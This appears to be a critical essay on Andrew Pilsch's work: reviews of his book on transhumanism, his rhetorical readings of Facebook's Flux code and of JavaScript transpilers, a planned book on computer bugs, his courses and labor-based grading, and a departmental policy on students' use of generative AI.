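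The least enthusiastic review was by Ronald F. White in *Choice*, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy. White (2017), in *Andrew Pilsch, Transhumanism*, described an expensive book, full of "isms", for a narrow group of specialists, and saw no attempt to win over general readers or students. The point about difficulty is fair, as the pages on Jameson show. But White also called transhumanism a subject that was popular in the 1980s and 1990s and said most of the sources date from then. That is a poor description of at least the introduction, which relies on a 2005 book by Jameson, a 2009 book by Wolfe, a 2011 collection of debates between transhumanists and their critics, and a 2013 book by Agar.

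Raulerson recommended the book enthusiastically and admired its range of material and subtle readings. His main complaint was that Pilsch treated fascism as little more than a misreading of Nietzsche. In the chapter on fandom, for example, Pilsch blames the failure of Slan Center largely on outside pressures, while Raulerson suspects that reactionary fantasies are built into the idea of fans as a superior breed. Raulerson overstates the case somewhat, since Pilsch does find the fans' talk of strength alarming, but the chapter on modernism supports his complaint. Pilsch faults Marinetti there mainly for machismo and for reading Nietzsche like a sulky teenager, although Marinetti went on to help write the Italian Fascist manifesto of 1919.

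Raulerson also objected to what the book leaves out about the natural world. Pilsch quotes at length from More's "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999), in which More tells Nature that she seems to have lost interest in human evolution and that people will now amend their own constitution. Raulerson took this as renouncing any responsibility for other living things. That reading of More is reasonable, but it fits Loy poorly, because her speaker recognizes herself in a cat and a cloud of flies. Pilsch had the material for an ecological answer but didn't develop it.

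Raulerson's harder question in the review is whose body is supposed to become the site of utopia. Life extension would depend on laboratories, supply chains and a lot of money, and Raulerson calculated that in a collapsing civilization it could serve at best a handful of very rich people. Pilsch says he aims to include all bodies and minds, but he doesn't explain who would pay for the treatment or who would receive it first.

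## Research on software, teaching, and AI in the classroom

After *Transhumanism*, Pilsch wrote less about future human bodies and more about the software people already use. The clearest example is "Events in Flux", a 2020 article about Facebook in *Computers and Composition*. He had given a talk on the same subject to the Rhetoric Society of America two years earlier. In the article, Pilsch starts from the common complaint that people argue badly on Facebook and looks for part of the cause in how the company's engineers organize their code.

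### One click through Facebook's code

Flux is a design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring programming problem. Facebook presented it publicly in 2014 as a way to organize the code behind a web page. One problem it addressed was that the count of unread messages, shown in one part of the page, could disagree with the list of conversations in another, so a user might click on a notification and find nothing new. Under the older design, a change in one part of the page could set off changes in several others, and engineers had trouble tracing the mistake.

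In Flux, every change moves in the same direction. Suppose a user opens an unread conversation. The code that draws that part of the screen, called a view, creates an "action", a small record that the user has opened conversation 12. A dispatcher passes the action to the "stores", which hold the page's data. One store marks conversation 12 as read, and another lowers the unread count from three to two. The views then redraw themselves from the new data. A view can't change a store directly, and the dispatcher rejects any second action that arrives before it has finished with the first. If the user sends a reply, a new action goes through the same steps.

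Pilsch treats this design as a case of *detractio*, the rhetorical device of leaving things out to direct an audience's attention. Roman teachers of rhetoric counted it among the basic ways to change a phrase. Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", for example, leaves out the "and". With Flux, programmers can no longer update the unread count from wherever is convenient, so anyone looking for an error has fewer places to search.

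Facebook's critics say that its software discourages reflection and encourages escalating hot takes. Pilsch argues that Flux takes feedback out of the code and so contributes to a lack of feedback among the site's users.

This step depends on two different meanings of "feedback". In the code, it means a view changing the data that produced it, while in an argument it means a response that makes someone think again. Engineers can remove the first kind without affecting the second. The user in the example sees the unread count fall at once, and if a friend objects to a post, Flux will display the objection like any other message. Programmers also use one-way designs for shopping sites and to-do lists, where users aren't arguing with anyone. Twitter's users had been quarreling for years before the company rebuilt its mobile site in 2017 with Redux, a popular tool modeled partly on Flux.

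Facebook's ranking system is a more direct explanation. *Rubles and Rhetoric*, an article about divisive political advertising on the site, describes how controversial ads usually drew more comments, shares and reactions, which led Facebook's software to show them to more people. Because this is a powerful feedback loop, Pilsch's claim about feedback can apply only to the code that manages the page, not to the platform as a whole.

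Reading code can establish what a program allows. Anyone who reads a Flux application can confirm that its views don't write to its stores, which no survey of users would reveal. Pilsch's method, "rhetorical code studies", comes from Kevin Brock, who was using the name by 2013 and later made it the title of a book, *Rhetorical code studies* (2019). The book's subtitle refers to arguments "in and around code", and the word "around" is useful here because Flux, if it affects users at all, probably does so through the engineers, by making some features easy to build and others hard. Interviews with those engineers, or a history of the features they gave up on, could test that.

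Testing the effect on users would require an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to two pages that look identical, only one of which runs on Flux, and measure how long they wait before replying, how often they rewrite or delete a comment, and whether their exchanges get angrier. The most likely result is no difference, since a working page behaves the same way in either version. It would be more promising to vary the ranking of posts or add a short delay before a comment appears. Some rhetoric scholars study users directly. *Sneaky Rhetorics*, an article on people who read social media without posting, uses a time-use study to examine how the habit affects their feelings. Pilsch concludes that studying code is crucial to understanding digital writing, though the Flux example suggests that this approach is more useful for proposing causes than for confirming them.

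"Translating the Future" (2018), an earlier article on programming, has a similar strength and weakness. It is about transpilers, programs such as Babel that let developers write in a version of JavaScript that no browser yet supports by converting the code into an older version. Pilsch connects this to the media theorist Vilém Flusser's idea that people were coming to see progress as running from the future to the present. Pilsch also suggests that transpilers may change how standards are made. The technical observation is sharp, but the "future" here was a standard that a committee had already approved and browsers were slow to adopt.

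### Speaking obscurely about large things

In "Invoking Darkness" (*Philosophy and Rhetoric*, 2017), Pilsch recommends deliberate obscurity for certain subjects. He calls it *skotison*, Greek for "darken it", a term he takes from the rhetoric scholar Richard Lanham. It does nearly the reverse of *detractio*, which helps an audience focus. As a warning, the Roman teacher Quintilian passed on a story about an instructor who used the word as a command to his pupils and praised one speech by saying that even he hadn't understood it.

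Pilsch writes about what he calls "boundless agencies", such as climates, ecosystems, pandemics and economies. They affect everyone, but nobody can point to one or walk around it. Many rhetoric scholars had recently become interested in nonhuman things, often under the influence of object-oriented ontology, a philosophy that holds that objects have a reality apart from human uses. Some of these scholars proposed building objects that simulate how a nonhuman thing works. Pilsch thinks this approach suits things with clear boundaries. In his view, describing a climate in language made for objects misrepresents it as just another object, while a speaker who invokes it obscurely can at least convey that it is beyond the audience's understanding.

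The idea probably owes something to horror fiction. Pilsch gave a paper called "Toward An Eldritch Rhetoric" in 2014 and taught a course at Arizona State on H. P. Lovecraft, whose narrators keep insisting that they can't describe what they have seen. But people who hear about climate change need more than the dread Lovecraft's readers feel. They also have to choose between policies, so they need to know roughly how much warming to expect and what would reduce it. Companies that profit from delay have also found obscurity useful. Pilsch has a good case against false clarity, but it works better for making an audience take a danger seriously than for helping it decide what to do.

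### Hidden workers and computer bugs

Pilsch and Shawna Ross, who co-wrote the Henry James grant application, edited *Humans at Work in the Digital Age* (2019), a collection of fourteen chapters on "digital textual labor", the physical and mental work of producing and handling text on computers. Readers never notice much of this work, and the editors wanted to draw attention to the people who do it. They returned to the subject in a chapter on digital labor for a 2023 handbook, of which Pilsch says he wrote forty percent.

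Pilsch is writing a book on media archaeology called *The World According to Computer Bugs*. Media archaeology studies older, failed or overlooked media technologies to understand present ones. Pilsch argues that bugs are evidence that computation can't capture the whole world. He also thinks anxiety about bugs has had an outsized effect on society over the past 75 years because so much now depends on software.

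The planned chapters begin with error in the work of Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Grace Hopper, the programming pioneer who liked to tell of a moth that operators found inside a Harvard computer. Later chapters pair the Y2K bug with the launch of Windows 95, and cover software piracy in the era of the file-sharing service Napster. Another is about functional programming, a style in which programmers build software from small operations that avoid changing existing data. The last planned topic is the belief, popular in Silicon Valley, that the world is a computer simulation. Pilsch hasn't published that chapter, but the link to error is probably that people who believe in the simulation sometimes treat odd coincidences as glitches in the program.

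The project has changed since about 2020, when Pilsch called it *Immutability* and put more stress on accidents. In programming, immutable data is never altered after it is created. The program makes a changed copy instead, so one part of the software can't unexpectedly change data that another part is using. Flux is a similar precaution, so the Facebook article and the book both concern how programmers guard against accidents. The earlier plan also had a chapter, missing from the newer description, on the decline of post-structuralist theory and the rise of research on infrastructure.

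Y2K will be an important test of the argument about anxiety. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and little went wrong on the day. Perhaps people overreacted, or perhaps the repairs worked. The spending shows that a bug can lead people to spend a great deal, but a historian would still have to separate what was spent out of fear from the ordinary cost of fixing faulty software.

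### Courses and teaching

In an undated teaching statement, Pilsch connects his classes to his book on transhumanism. He writes that new technologies put evolutionary pressure on people and that a teacher should equip students to deal with it. He calls the technical communication classroom "a workshop for applied transhumanism" and the science fiction classroom a place to consider transhumanism's philosophical implications. He probably wrote most of the statement at Penn State, since he describes students there and calls teaching science fiction a new experience.

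The applied transhumanism is quite practical. Pilsch had found that many technical writing students had already written professionally in internships but knew little about producing digital documents. He therefore had them spend as much time on how they wrote as on what they wrote, and assigned web page design as well as reports. He also taught general ways of solving digital problems, because any particular tool would soon be out of date. This is sensible teaching, but "applied transhumanism" is too grand a name for it. Pilsch also promises students "marketable" skills, which fits poorly with the complaint in the book that transhumanism has become a market.

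Pilsch's *Digital Authoring Practices* (2021) is a later version of the workshop, a course Pilsch developed for Texas A&M. Students did a lab exercise each Wednesday, then wrote two or three pages on what they had made, what went wrong and whether they had fixed it. The final project could be a website, a Twitter bot or "something entirely other". Pilsch called numerical marks meaningless and replaced them with labor-based grading, in which the grade depends on how much satisfactory work a student completes. Ten satisfactory lab reports counted toward an A, eight toward a B and six toward a C. Students whose work fell short got detailed comments and two weeks to revise it.

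Pilsch's *Science Fiction* (2022) used the same system for a history of the genre from Edgar Rice Burroughs's *A Princess of Mars* to Martha Wells's *All Systems Red*. One assignment asked students to describe a scene from their own lives in the style of an author on the syllabus. Another asked whether William Gibson's *Neuromancer* is still relevant, given that "we all basically live in the world Gibson imagined". For the last assignment, students invented a fandom for a text without one and produced its fan fiction, memes or magazines. His book's chapter on the Slan Shack explains why a scholar would take such material seriously.

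Pilsch's 2023 course *Modern Rhetorical Theory* is more conventional, with two papers, a take-home exam and percentage weights, though its weekly headings are unconventional. Students read Freud under "Why Do People Do Dumb Things?" and returned to ancient Greek ideas under "What Did Those Greek Guys Know, Anyway?" They also read Edward Bernays on propaganda and Kenneth Burke on Hitler's rhetoric. They then applied the theories to tourism, using an episode of *The Simpsons* about a theme park. For the first paper, they had to name the most important present-day issue that needs a new theory of persuasion.

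Pilsch's 2024 graduate seminar, *Contemporary Rhetorical Theory*, starts from the claims that people experience reality through screens that work rhetorically and that a rhetorician's job is to determine timing. It follows the field's shift over fifty years from language to infrastructure. Pilsch's own research has shifted similarly, from transhumanist writing to how Facebook's code runs.

In 2024 Pilsch published an article in *Learning, Media and Technology* on minimal computing, which favors simple tools such as plain text files over elaborate software. Judging by its title, the article is about using these tools to manage how students write. In a 2018 talk, Pilsch had argued that minimal computing can also mean minimal complexity, because a simpler system has fewer ways to fail. That is useful in a class, though plain tools can be harder for beginners. Someone who has only used Microsoft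 Word has to learn several new things to turn a plain text file into a web page.

### Generative AI

Pilsch wrote Homework Copia, a Twitter bot that generates variations on "My dog ate my homework". It imitates an exercise by the Renaissance scholar Erasmus, who rewrote "Your letter pleased me greatly" 195 ways to show students how to develop an abundant style. The bot does the rewriting for students, which is a problem because Erasmus's students were supposed to learn by doing it themselves.

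The Texas A&M English department makes much the same point in its "Statement on Generative AI", which Pilsch included in the rhetoric syllabus and in the syllabus for *Studies in Genre* (2023), a graduate seminar on robots, cyborgs and artificial intelligence in American science fiction. In 2023 Pilsch and his colleague Jason Crider gave a talk at the university's Center for Teaching Excellence about writing a "Statement on Generative AI and Writing", which is very probably the same document, though neither syllabus lists its authors. Both courses began in January 2023, but the statement mentions Google's chatbot Bard, which the public couldn't use until March, so Pilsch probably added it to the syllabi during or after the term.

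The department opposes generative AI "as a replacement for the act of writing", arguing that people refine their thoughts by putting them into words. It doesn't ban the tools, but students who use them must hand in an extra one or two pages saying which tools they used, what prompts they gave, how they incorporated the results, and how using AI shaped their thinking about the assignment. Undocumented use counts as plagiarism. Students are also responsible for checking facts, and the department treats errors in citations or basic facts as a violation of academic integrity.

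The question about thinking is the best part of the policy, because it makes students consider what they left to AI. It is also easy to evade. A student who hides AI use writes nothing extra, while an honest one in the graduate seminar may have to write two more pages to accompany a position paper of two or three. A chatbot could write those pages too. The rule on errors seems too harsh because, read literally, it puts a wrong date in the same category as cheating. AI also creates a problem for Pilsch's labor-based grading, in which four satisfactory assignments earn an A in science fiction, because a teacher can no longer assume that the student did all the work.

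The department's policy is fairly permissive for its time. Texas A&M University's *Generative AI Syllabus Statement Considerations* (2023) recommended that instructors set their own rules, and collected examples from other universities ranging from complete bans to open use with attribution. The English department did not limit the share of AI-generated text in a student's work, which one example, from the University of Colorado, capped at 25 percent. The university has since published two recommended statements of its own in *Empower Your Teaching*, where the director of the Center for Teaching Excellence describes preparing students for an "AI-augmented workplace".

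Texas A&M University lists "Critical AI" among Pilsch's research areas. He served on the English department's search committee for a post in that field in 2023 and 2024, became AI adviser to the university's Innovative Teaching Fellows in 2024, and reviewed a manuscript for the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. He has made no known public comments on AI risk or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.
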